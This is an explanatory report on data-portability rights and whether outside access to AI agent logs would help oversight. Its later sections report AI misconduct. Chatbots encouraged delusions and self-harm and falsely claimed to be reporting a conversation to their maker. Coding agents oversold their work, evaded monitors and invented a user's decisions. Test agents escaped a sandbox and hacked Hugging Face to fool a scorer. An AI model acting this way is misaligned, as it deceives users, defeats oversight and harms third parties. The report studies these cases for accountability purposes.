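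Consent does not fully solve this problem. In the model, good borrowers tend to share their data, so lenders treat a refusal as a sign of bad credit. When the fintech gains a large enough lead, every borrower ends up worse off. Borrowers who share pay more because competition is weaker. Those who refuse, even purely for privacy, pay more because lenders suspect they have bad credit. The result disappears if several fintechs have similar abilities.

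Babina and colleagues are more optimistic. They fitted a different model to UK data and found that open banking benefited all customers, even when lenders used the data to screen them. The benefit of new competition outweighed the harm from lenders' suspicion of people who kept their data private, partly because so many people refused to share data for privacy reasons that lenders could infer little from a refusal.

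That suspicion could be useful for oversight. An insurer that refuses to show its auditor the agent's log ought to face questions, and it might share the log to avoid them. But an insurer might also refuse because the log contains photographs of its customers' homes. If auditors could accept a version without the photographs, the insurer would find it harder to justify refusing on privacy grounds.

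### The US dispute over price

Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act gave US consumers a right to their financial data, but the right needs a detailed rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to work in practice. In October 2024 the bureau issued a rule that barred banks from charging other companies for access to this data. Banks sued, and in October 2025 a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau prepared a new version.

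The dispute now centres on data-access fees. In early August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fee structure.

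Economic theory gives some reason to worry about fees. A bank is the only source of its customers' full account history, so Babina and colleagues expect it to charge too much and share too little if it can set the price. The harmful outcome that He and colleagues describe is most likely when a bank is willing to sell its data. An AI provider would be in a similar position because only it would hold some of its agent's records. A fee per log entry would be a particular problem for the insurer, because its auditor needs the accepted claims as well as the refusals.

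Fees are one obstacle to wider use of open banking in the US. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* also identifies technical and operational barriers and a lack of standardisation.

### What separated strong mandates from weak ones

The successful mandates shared several features. Lyons tested transfer speed directly, but the importance of the features below is mostly inferred from comparing cases.

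| Condition | Phone numbers | Bank data | Agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple object | One number | Mainly balances and transactions | Tool calls, approvals, model versions and more, with no agreed list |
| A common standard | A central database in the US | Shared specifications in the UK; patchy in the US | Several competing drafts |
| A supervised recipient | Another phone company | A company with government authorisation | No general licence for log auditors |
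| A low price | Free in some countries, costly in others | Free under UK rules; disputed in the US | EU ban on switching charges from January 2027, with no matching right for independent auditors |
| An enforcer | Telecoms regulators | Financial and competition regulators | Depends on the law; none for most voluntary exports |

The other conditions are easier to meet when the thing being transferred is simple. Everyone agrees what a phone number is, so the regulator can concentrate on how quickly carriers transfer it. There is no agreement on what agent logs contain, so a log mandate needs to list the required fields before a deadline is much use.

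No company can make portability work alone. A US phone number could move only if the old and new carriers both took part. Similarly, a rival AI provider or testing firm would need software that could read the exported log. Supervising recipients serves a different purpose, to protect the data after export.

### How far the results carry over to agent logs

The phone studies give the leverage route limited support. They show that easier switching can change what large companies charge and move customers to better providers, though these effects vary with the speed of transfer and the size of the customer. None shows that a carrier fixed its network because customers threatened to leave. Chen and colleagues assumed that quality stayed roughly constant over the seven months they studied after portability.

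AI customers would also find it harder than mobile customers to judge quality. Mobile customers experienced every dropped call themselves, and the magazine *Consumer Reports* published ratings. An insurer does not experience a wrongful refusal by its AI system in the same way, and being able to switch providers helps little until somebody finds the fault.

These precedents are much less informative about the evidence route. A phone number contains no information about how the carrier behaves. Bank data contain more information, but mainly about the customer, and lenders use them to judge the borrower. An agent's log describes how the system behaved and may expose its provider. Unlike a phone company transferring a number, the provider therefore has a motive to leave things out.

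Errors are also easier to spot in the older cases. Customers stop receiving calls if their number fails to move, and they can see when a bank has omitted a salary payment. An auditor cannot detect a gap in an agent's log without a second record to compare it with. Open banking shows that regulators can build a secure, continuous connection on a large scale, but the connection alone does not supply that second record.

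The entry of new firms may be open banking's most encouraging result for oversight. Access to bank data attracted companies that knew how to use it, and access to agent logs might similarly attract firms that compare agents or look for faults. Fintechs earn money from loans and subscriptions, but a firm that checks logs needs a client willing to pay to learn about faults. Insurers have less reason to pay someone to look for wrongful refusals, so that work might need public funding or a legal duty to commission it.

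Governments could test this directly by introducing a log mandate in stages. The UK's £25 million threshold let researchers compare similar firms with and without data sharing. A similar threshold for AI customers would let them compare how many faults each group found, how long the faults had lasted and whether providers repaired them. Researchers would need all three measures, because better logs could increase the number of known faults even while harm fell.

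## What have rights to export data from online platforms and cloud services achieved?

Open banking became established in the UK after regulators made the largest banks build a common system for sharing customers' data. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a much broader right to export their data, but it doesn't require any company to build a way to receive that data. Since the right took effect in May 2018, researchers have found that most companies send a file when asked, but almost no other service accepts it.

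### What Article 20 lets a person take

Article 20 covers personal data that someone has "provided" to a company, if the company processes the data automatically and relies on the person's consent or on a contract. The company must supply the data in "a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format", normally within a month and free of charge. Wong and Henderson (2019) note in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice* that EU data protection authorities read "provided" broadly, to include what a person types or uploads and what the service observes, such as search queries or location.

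The right excludes inferred data, meaning conclusions, such as a credit rating, that a company draws from other data. The usual justification is that these conclusions are the company's own intellectual work, according to a legal analysis cited in *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021).

That exclusion would prevent the householder with the burst pipe from getting the conclusion she disputes, that the damage was gradual, because the agent inferred it. She could still ask the insurer for her claim form and photographs, and probably for the record of when she uploaded them. The GDPR's older right of access, in Article 15, covers more personal data and would serve her better. Two companies in Wong and Henderson's test suggested using it instead. Courts have dealt with the access right many times, but IAPP's *Data portability in the EU* reports that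 the portability right hardly ever reaches them.

A person may also have one company send their data directly to another, but only "where technically feasible". The GDPR doesn't require companies to make direct transfer feasible, and the authorities' guidance describes interoperable systems only as a desired outcome. A company that never builds an interface can therefore decline direct transfers indefinitely.

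### What happened when researchers asked for their data

Wong and Henderson wrote a program that emailed requests to 230 organisations holding data about Wong, starting on the day the GDPR took effect. Within three months, 172 (74.8 percent) had completed the request, including 32 that said they held nothing beyond an email address and correspondence. Another 33 never replied.

The replies varied widely in quality. Many organisations sent spreadsheets, but one bank sent paper scans of tables, which software cannot easily process. One reply contained other people's personal data. One organisation said it held no data and then sent some a month later. Wong and Henderson examined the file types and the process but not the contents, so they could not tell how many other replies were incomplete.

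Syrmoudis and colleagues did check the contents of the exports. In 2020 they sent requests to 182 online services, including many of the most visited websites in Germany. Of these, 74.2 percent sent an export in time, almost the same share as two years earlier, although the typical wait had fallen from 19 days to 4. Only 52 services, or 29 percent, sent everything the researchers had knowingly provided, in a suitable format and on time. The researchers couldn't test whether the observed data were complete, because they didn't know how much each service had recorded about them. An auditor who has only an agent's own log likewise can't tell whether the log is complete.

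Services did much worse at importing data than at exporting it. Syrmoudis and colleagues looked for import functions at 190 services, and none directly offered to import a file that another service had produced in response to a portability request. More than three quarters had no import function at all. Financial services were the most likely to offer a full import, probably because a separate EU directive requires banks to help customers switch accounts. Yet more than 90 percent of the financial and legal services in the sample failed the Article 20 test for exports, mainly because of poor formats.

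Services' support for data portability barely improved over time. Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags (2024), in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries*, repeated the requests at 129 services in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and 31, 29 and 33 percent complied fully, respectively. Only 16 percent did so in all three years, and 53 percent never did. Roughly 70 percent of the services had no import function in 2020, and only three of those added one. Weak enforcement may be part of the reason. As of November 2020, a public tracker of GDPR penalties listed no fines for breaking Article 20.

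It is unclear how many people use the right. The 2024 study cites a 2019 survey in which 6 to 19 percent of respondents, depending on the country, said they had exercised it, while IAPP's contacts across Europe had the impression that people rarely do. Some respondents may have been thinking of an access request, which companies also confuse with a portability request. Twenty of the 135 services that sent an export in 2020 treated the portability request as one for access.

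### Continuous access under the Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) goes further than Article 20, but only for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that the European Commission designates. By April 2026 there were seven, including Apple, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet. Their main duties have applied since March 2024. The figures below come from the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanied the Commission's first review of the law.

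| Duty | Who benefits | What the gatekeeper must offer | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(9) | Individual users, and third parties they authorise | Free, real-time transfer of the user's data | "Thousands" of users; around 40 third parties connected |
| Article 6(10) | Businesses that sell or publish through the platform | Free, real-time access to data from their use of it and from their customers' activity | "A large number" each month |
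| Article 6(7) | Developers and device makers | Free, effective interoperability with features of the operating system or virtual assistant | Solutions for 22 requests at Apple, 7 at Microsoft and none at Alphabet |

Under Article 6(9), a user can give another company a single authorisation to collect new data at regular intervals. Alphabet offers daily, weekly or monthly deliveries, and Meta has added recurring transfers. Neither offered this at first, and both improved their tools after outside companies complained and the Commission took up the complaints. One recipient, Fabric, turns people's exported data into background information that those people can share with AI agents. The name of another recipient, the Smart Data Donation Service, suggests that some people pass on their data without intending to switch services.

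Thousands of users is a very small share of the EU's population of about 450 million. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the DMA has made digital markets fairer and more open and needs no amendment. The Commission enforces the DMA, so it was partly evaluating its own work, and it had only two years of experience to draw on.

A different DMA duty seems to have changed behaviour more. Apple and Alphabet had to show users a screen listing alternative browsers, and Mozilla reported that Firefox's daily users on iPhones doubled in Germany and France. Unlike an export tool, a choice screen appears without users having to look for it. AI logs would probably get more use if a mandate required sending them to an auditor by default than if it only let insurers download them.

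Interoperability has been slow to arrive. Meta published terms for connecting other messaging services to WhatsApp in March 2024, and the first two services launched in November 2025. Apple received 102 requests for access to features of its operating systems between May and December 2025. Alphabet had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had not released a solution for any of them.

### Apple and the meaning of "integrity"

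In March 2025 the Commission adopted two decisions specifying how Apple must comply with Article 6(7). One governed how Apple handles developers' requests, and the other required it to open nine iPhone features to other companies' connected devices, such as watches and earbuds.

Gatekeepers object that interoperability costs a lot, harms customers and weakens security and privacy. The DMA allows them to take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of their systems, so their obligations depend largely on what counts as integrity.

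The Commission gave the word a narrow meaning in the Apple case. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes the Commission's reasoning that EU legislators had considered cyber security and data protection as further grounds for restricting access and had rejected them. Apple also could not refuse other companies just because it did not trust them, since trust is a subjective judgement that nobody outside Apple can verify. Privacy and security laws still bind everyone involved, but the gatekeeper cannot enforce them by shutting out rivals.

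Apple challenged both decisions in the EU courts in May 2025, and the Commission's April 2026 review mentions no judgment. Despite the challenge, Apple had opened several of the nine features by December 2025, including easier pairing and improved notifications, and was due to open more during 2026.

An AI provider that refused to export logs on security grounds would raise a similar dispute. The Commission's reasoning suggests a workable test, which is whether someone else can check the risk. A provider could meet that test by showing that a particular field reveals a password, for example, but not by merely asserting that auditors are careless.

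### Google and rival AI assistants

The second dispute concerns AI directly. On Android phones, Google's assistant Gemini can respond to a spoken command while the screen is off, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, but rival assistants mostly cannot. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 and issued a binding decision on 16 July.

The decision covers 11 features, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. They let an assistant start when the user calls it, gather context from apps and sensors, act in other apps, and use the phone's computing resources. Google must open them free of charge, on its own and other manufacturers' Android phones, by 1 August 2027. Google has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Users decide what each assistant can access.

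Google may require assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards before they can use five of the most sensitive features, including control of other apps. Google or an independent certifier must decide within four weeks of an application. Wolters Kluwer points out that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. The conditions are also vague. For instance, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which no simple measurement can settle. Wolters Kluwer finds this hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, though it accepts that the Commission may see AI agents as riskier than earbuds.

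Zhang and Xu propose certification to limit a platform's power to refuse, but certification loses much of that benefit if the platform chooses who applies the standard. A log mandate would have the same weakness if it let AI providers certify their own auditors.

Two other changes between the April draft and the final decision could make it harder to check Google's compliance. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final text requires them only for the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. The draft also named specific programming interfaces in places where the final text describes only the ability a rival must have. Outsiders can test whether a documented interface works as described by calling it, but it is harder to test whether a rival has received "the same functionalities". A log mandate would likewise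 be easier to enforce if it listed the fields and the interface than if it required "effective access".

A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, from January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says Google may first assess whether a recipient poses serious security or data protection risks. The decision also sets a formula for the price of the data.

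Google appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court in September 2026, arguing that they would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It objects that rivals could see personal search queries without enough anonymisation (Sood, 2026, *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*). The decisions bind Google unless a court suspends or annuls them. The Android deadline is still months away, so nobody can yet measure whether users will choose other assistants.

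### Cloud services

The DMA's results so far provide little evidence about cloud computing, because none of the 23 services that the Commission had designated by April 2026 was a cloud service. In November 2025, the Commission opened two investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers, and a third into whether the DMA's existing duties suit cloud services. All three were still open at the time of the review. For now, the Data Act is the main EU law on switching between cloud services.

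The investigations matter for agents because many companies use AI models through these two clouds. If the Commission designated Azure, the insurer could argue that Article 6(10) entitles it to free, real-time access to data from its use of the service, which might include its agent's tool calls. Unlike the Data Act's switching right, Article 6(10) doesn't depend on the customer leaving. Some businesses also told the Commission they worry that cloud operators can collect a great deal of data about their customers and could use it to compete with them.

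### Would an auditor use what others leave unused?

Export rights can go unused because no service imports the data. A music service's export is of little use if its rivals can't read it, and smaller rivals have rarely built import tools, even though they have the most to gain. Agent logs could also go unused if the only likely recipients were other AI providers. Auditors largely avoid this problem because they only need to load and compare the records, not continue the service, and clients pay them to do it. A firm that audits twenty insurers could write one import tool for each AI provider and reuse it.

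However, providers might also export less data if recipients can make good use of it. Syrmoudis and colleagues expected the most popular services to export the least, but found that they exported more kinds of data than their smaller competitors. They attribute this to the lack of direct transfers, which meant that exports posed little competitive threat. The follow-up study found that websites with more third-party trackers, which let other companies follow visitors, exported fewer kinds of data. If the popular services did export more because the threat was small, a provider that exports detailed logs today, when few people examine them, may become more selective once auditors start finding faults.

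Differences in how providers record data are harder to overcome. Article 20 of the GDPR sets requirements for the file format but not for what the file's contents mean. Two AI providers could both send logs in JSON, a common machine-readable text format, but one could use "closed" for a refused claim and the other for any finished claim. An auditor can learn both vocabularies and spread the cost over its clients, but it cannot restore a field missing from the logs, such as the model version.

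The remaining reason is that the user may gain too little to bother. Someone who downloads years of social media posts gets a large file that may take an afternoon to sort through. An insurer has more at stake, but little reason to pay for an audit that looks for its own wrongful refusals. An auditor can't get the data without the user's cooperation, because both Article 20 and the DMA let a third party receive it only if the user agrees. Auditors would therefore see logs mainly from insurers that were willing to be checked, and those probably don't have the most wrongful refusals. To reach the others, a law would have to require insurers to commission audits or give auditors their own right to the data, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for vetted researchers.

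## Have outsiders found hidden problems when they obtained records?

Outsiders with access to records have found problems that the companies running the systems had missed or not disclosed. A US government department detected a break-in at Microsoft, Uber drivers worked out how the company's share of fares varied, and researchers documented chatbots encouraging delusions. Most of these records came from people who chose to collect or share them, so although they are good evidence that a problem exists, they are poor evidence of how common it is.

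### The email break-in that a paid log exposed

In May 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email accounts hosted by Microsoft. They had stolen a signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that Microsoft's systems accept as proof of login. A separate flaw let these passes open almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public-private body that investigated major cyber incidents, counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims.

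Microsoft controlled the records of who had opened which mailbox, and it sold the most useful log, MailItemsAccessed, only with a premium licence. The US State Department had bought that licence, and its security team had written a rule to flag unusual mailbox access. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. Some earlier alerts had been false alarms, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft had not noticed the break-in. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

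Few, if any, of the other victims had the premium licence. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that hackers had entered the department's accounts, and at first dated the access to 21 June. Audit logs Microsoft later supplied showed access on 6 June. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the department but could not provide earlier entries because it had never collected them. British victims lacked the same logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. A right to export existing logs would not have produced the missing entries.

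Finding the problem also took expertise in analysing the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail, and that smaller ones would struggle to do so. The State Department's team had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. An insurer that received its claims agent's full log might still have missed the burst-pipe refusals if nobody there could write a rule to flag them.

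Microsoft also lacked the logs to determine how the hackers had stolen its key. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation, but soon realised it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. For those six months, customers judged their risk using a mistaken account, and none had the records to challenge it.

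In July 2023 Microsoft announced that it would give standard customers detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost. It also extended default log retention for these customers from 90 to 180 days. The board later recommended that all cloud providers include security logs in their basic service. It also wanted providers to keep access logs for signing keys for at least two years after a key expires.

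The case is strong evidence that customers with detailed logs can catch what a provider misses. The log was also unusually trustworthy. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recreated the attack and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. But the hackers were outsiders, so Microsoft had less reason to leave things out of the log than a provider would if the log showed a fault in its own agent.

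### What Uber drivers learned by pooling their data

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare in the UK, most recently 25 percent. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, under which an algorithm sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber stopped showing drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking. One driver had learned from a passenger that he was getting £32 of a £64 fare, but drivers could not tell whether such trips were typical.

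*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the records of 258 Uber drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Uber held the data, and drivers obtained it mainly through the GDPR's right of access, not the narrower portability right in Article 20. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit for gig workers, made the requests on their behalf. The researchers also asked drivers what to measure, and drivers wanted hourly pay to include the time they spend waiting for a job, which Uber doesn't count as working time.

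| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, without waiting time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean share of fares | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of fares | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's hourly income from a driver on a trip, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation and do not deduct drivers' costs such as fuel. They compare the year before the change with the year after. The last row compares the period from January 2020 to February 2022 with the period from March 2023 to October 2024.

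Uber's average share of fares was stable, as the company had said, but the average hid a large change in how Uber split individual fares. It kept more than half of some fares and lost money on others, and its share tended to be highest on the most expensive trips. Among 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. In most months from 2023 on, drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

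The study's claim that pay became less predictable has weaker support. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay less accurately than guessing the average would have. Binns and colleagues read this as a sign that drivers' old knowledge had become useless. But a model trained on 2019 trips explained about 83 percent of the variation in 2024 pay, well after dynamic pricing began. Something else, perhaps a change in Uber's data files, may explain part of the first model's failure.

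Getting the files often took complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and the files were hard to use. A typical response contained 40 to 45 of them, with no trip number to link a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by time. In February 2022 the field for the passenger's fare began to hold something else, which left a year without usable data on Uber's share. A rule requiring stable definitions and a shared trip number would have removed much of this work.

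The sample is small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers with grievances may have been more likely to join. Passenger demand and the number of drivers also changed during the period, so the study cannot show that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay. The figures for Uber's share are more reliable because they follow directly from how Uber divided each fare.

Uber began showing drivers its average weekly share of fares around the end of 2024, though Binns and colleagues don't link this to their work. A weekly average can still hide high shares on individual trips. In the US, *FairFare* (2025) pooled 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for a disclosure law. Passengers paid an average of $24.71, of which drivers received $13.60 before tips. According to Binns and colleagues, the project influenced a Colorado law that requires platforms to tell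 drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

The drivers are more like the householder with the burst pipe than like the insurer, because an algorithm made decisions about them. One householder's file would show a single refusal, which might look reasonable. A consumer group with several hundred files could see the same exclusion recurring in burst-pipe claims.

### Chat histories from people who came to harm

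Some chatbot users have given their downloaded conversations to researchers. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected chats from 19 people who said, or whose relatives said, that their chatbot use was psychologically harmful. Some answered a public survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation. The chats contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o.

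The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had an AI model label every message. The chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, although the study can't show which caused which. People checked every message the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9 percent.

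Some of the other numbers are less reliable. The AI model's labels matched the majority view of human reviewers 77.9 percent of the time overall, but agreement was close to chance on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities. The paper also gives conflicting figures, 33 and 17 percent, for how often chatbots encouraged violence after a user expressed violent thoughts. Moore and colleagues published their labels and analysis code but withheld the full conversations for privacy reasons, so other researchers can check only part of the work.

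An auditor would also want to know which model wrote the replies, but the researchers couldn't tell for nine of the 19 people. They also discarded some histories because the files, such as images, were hard to process. A portability rule that required text files with the model version attached would have solved both problems.

Outsiders can also find problems in a single long transcript. Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. Fortune (2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words. Steven Adler, who had led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, obtained and examined the transcript. He found that ChatGPT had repeatedly told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review, which it could not do. Adler also ran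 a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages through automated tests that OpenAI had helped develop, and the tests flagged more than 85 percent of them for unwavering agreement with Brooks.

Adler showed that an outsider could apply a company's safety tools to a case the company had not publicly examined. OpenAI could have run the same tests on its own copy. According to Santa Clara University, Adler has also warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. His years at OpenAI helped him know what to look for, an advantage most users who download their chats will not have.

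Researchers have since used the donated chats to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) took transcripts from 18 users, stopped them at 677 points and measured how current chatbots would reply. It found that the chatbots still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. Because researchers can rerun the test on each new model, a record of past harm can help them check whether providers have fixed the problem. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathered 185 reports of harm, but reports written from memory are less useful for this because they cannot supply the exact exchanges the test needs.

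Moore and colleagues want AI companies to share anonymised records of harmful cases with independent researchers and public health authorities, along with borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Their own study excluded chat histories that showed no sign of delusion, so researchers need the borderline cases to tell which chatbot behaviours distinguish harmful conversations from ordinary ones.

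### Coding sessions that developers made public

Some software developers who use AI agents to write and test code install Entire, an open-source tool that saves each session's transcript alongside the resulting code. When developers publish both, anyone can read what the agent did. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 of these sessions, with 2 million tool calls, from more than 700 public projects. They removed names, passwords and other sensitive details before releasing the collection.

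In 41 percent of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code that the developer kept. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines of this code, compared with 0.12 in sessions where people wrote all the code. Agents paused to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted or objected in about half. The figure for users depends on an AI model's judgment of whether a user was objecting, which matched human reviewers' judgment 79 percent of the time.

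For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce had an AI model judge about 8,600 transcripts for misconduct, drawn from part of SWE-chat and from its own staff's work. It looked for overselling, which meant giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence supported, and monitor evasion, which meant weakening a review or check without permission. Transluce called a case severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going into live use.

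| Behaviour | SWE-chat: all cases | SWE-chat: severe | Transluce staff: all cases | Transluce staff: severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

In one severe case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions returned 16 blank answers. The agent made up an answer to each question and saved them as the user's decisions. The user noticed only when they saw a list of choices they had never made. Transcripts are particularly useful for finding this kind of fault because they contain both what the tool returned and what the agent told the user.

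Automated judging made the study possible, but the rates depend on the judge. Transluce refined the judge's instructions by checking samples by hand, and used a second AI model to challenge each severe verdict. This second check helps remove false accusations but cannot recover cases the first model missed. Omissions, such as an agent never starting a required review, were also hard to detect because the judge had to search the whole transcript to establish that a step was missing. Without the full code, Transluce often could not tell how much a skipped test mattered.

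A single user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Agents can only evade reviews that are required, so careful customers may appear to have worse agents than careless ones. A regulator comparing insurers by the number of violations in their logs would face the same problem, and would need to compare only claims subject to the same rules.

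Transluce published its data and its instructions to the judge, so anyone who doubts a verdict can read the transcript. This is an advantage over the chatbot research, and it was possible because the developers had already made their sessions public. An insurer could not publish its customers' claims this way.

### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

In all the cases so far, someone with an account or a legal right to their own data had to obtain the record first. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act removes that step for some researchers. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users that the European Commission has designated. Because individual data requests are hard to organise, Binns and colleagues want regulation alongside them, and they cite Article 40 as an example.

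Under Article 40(12) of the Act, researchers who meet certain conditions can study data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), vetted researchers can also obtain internal data, which might include records of how a recommendation algorithm ranks posts. The research must help detect or understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children, or assess what the platform does to reduce them.

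A researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision, and for many of the largest platforms that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator decides.

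Unlike portability, this procedure doesn't rely on users to volunteer, and it doesn't let the platform choose who examines it. But researchers must know what to ask for, which is difficult when they can't see what a company records. The detailed rules therefore require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold. Those rules took effect only on 29 October 2025, more than two years after the Act began to apply to the first large platforms.

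Early enforcement concerned the simpler route, access to public data. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, often leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. Reportedly, €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and the rest was for misleading blue checkmarks and a poor advertising archive.

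The most definite findings from those first two years were therefore about platforms' reluctance to give access. Internal data had been available too briefly for anyone to know what could be learned from it. If platforms resist sharing posts that anyone can view, AI providers will probably resist even more when asked to share agent logs. A similar law for AI would need deadlines and penalties from the start.

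Article 40 would not help with the claims agent, because a business tool used by insurers is not a large online platform and one company's wrongful refusals would hardly count as a systemic risk. A chatbot could be covered if the Commission designated it, but researchers would still have to connect their request to one of the systemic risks the Act covers.

### Who volunteers, and who should receive the logs

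The volunteers in these cases differ from other users in ways that can bias the results in either direction. Drivers who turn to a workers' organisation may have worse experiences than other drivers. The 19 chatbot users took part because they had come to harm, so their chats can't be used to estimate how many users are at risk. SWE-chat probably makes agents look better than they are, because Entire doesn't save a session if the developer abandons the agent's work. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if a fifth of all sessions had ended that way and scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100.

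The measured rate of monitor evasion can depend heavily on where the transcripts come from. In Transluce's two sets, the overall rate was about 20 times as high in SWE-chat as in transcripts from Transluce's own staff. The two groups did different work under different rules, so neither rate represents coding agents in general. Collecting more volunteered transcripts would make such rates more precise but not more representative.

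How users were selected matters much less when the aim is to show that a problem exists. One transcript in which an agent invents a user's decisions proves that agents sometimes do this, however unusual the user was. To measure how often it happens, an auditor needs a random sample from a complete list of sessions, including those of customers who would rather not take part. Only the provider is likely to have such a list, and it has little reason to share the list unless the law requires it.

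The best recipient therefore depends on the question. Customers should receive detailed logs automatically and at no extra charge. Storm-0558 showed that customers may be the first to notice trouble, and that nobody can recover entries the provider never made. Smaller customers would also need the right to send their logs to a specialist. The insurer, for example, could send them to a firm that watches for sudden changes in refusals across many clients.

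People affected by an automated decision should receive their own case records and be free to pool them through an organisation they trust. The Uber drivers needed this because the company had no interest in revealing how its share varied. Householders would need it too, since their insurer may gain from the refusals. Chatbot users already have their conversations, but researchers could do more with them if each reply were labelled with the model version.

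Independent researchers and regulators need access that doesn't depend on the consent of customers, users or the provider. An insurance regulator could draw a random sample of the claims agent's decisions from every insurer that uses it, including accepted claims, and have specialists check them. The regulator would then learn how common wrongful refusals are, which it couldn't learn from the insurer's own log or from householders' complaints.

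## Would a mandate have helped the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not plan to release. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it. According to OpenAI, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until 19 July. It publicly took responsibility two days later.

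OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done, which the newsletter Platformer describes as voluntary. The case therefore shows what outsiders can learn when the provider sets the terms.

### Three researchers and six days

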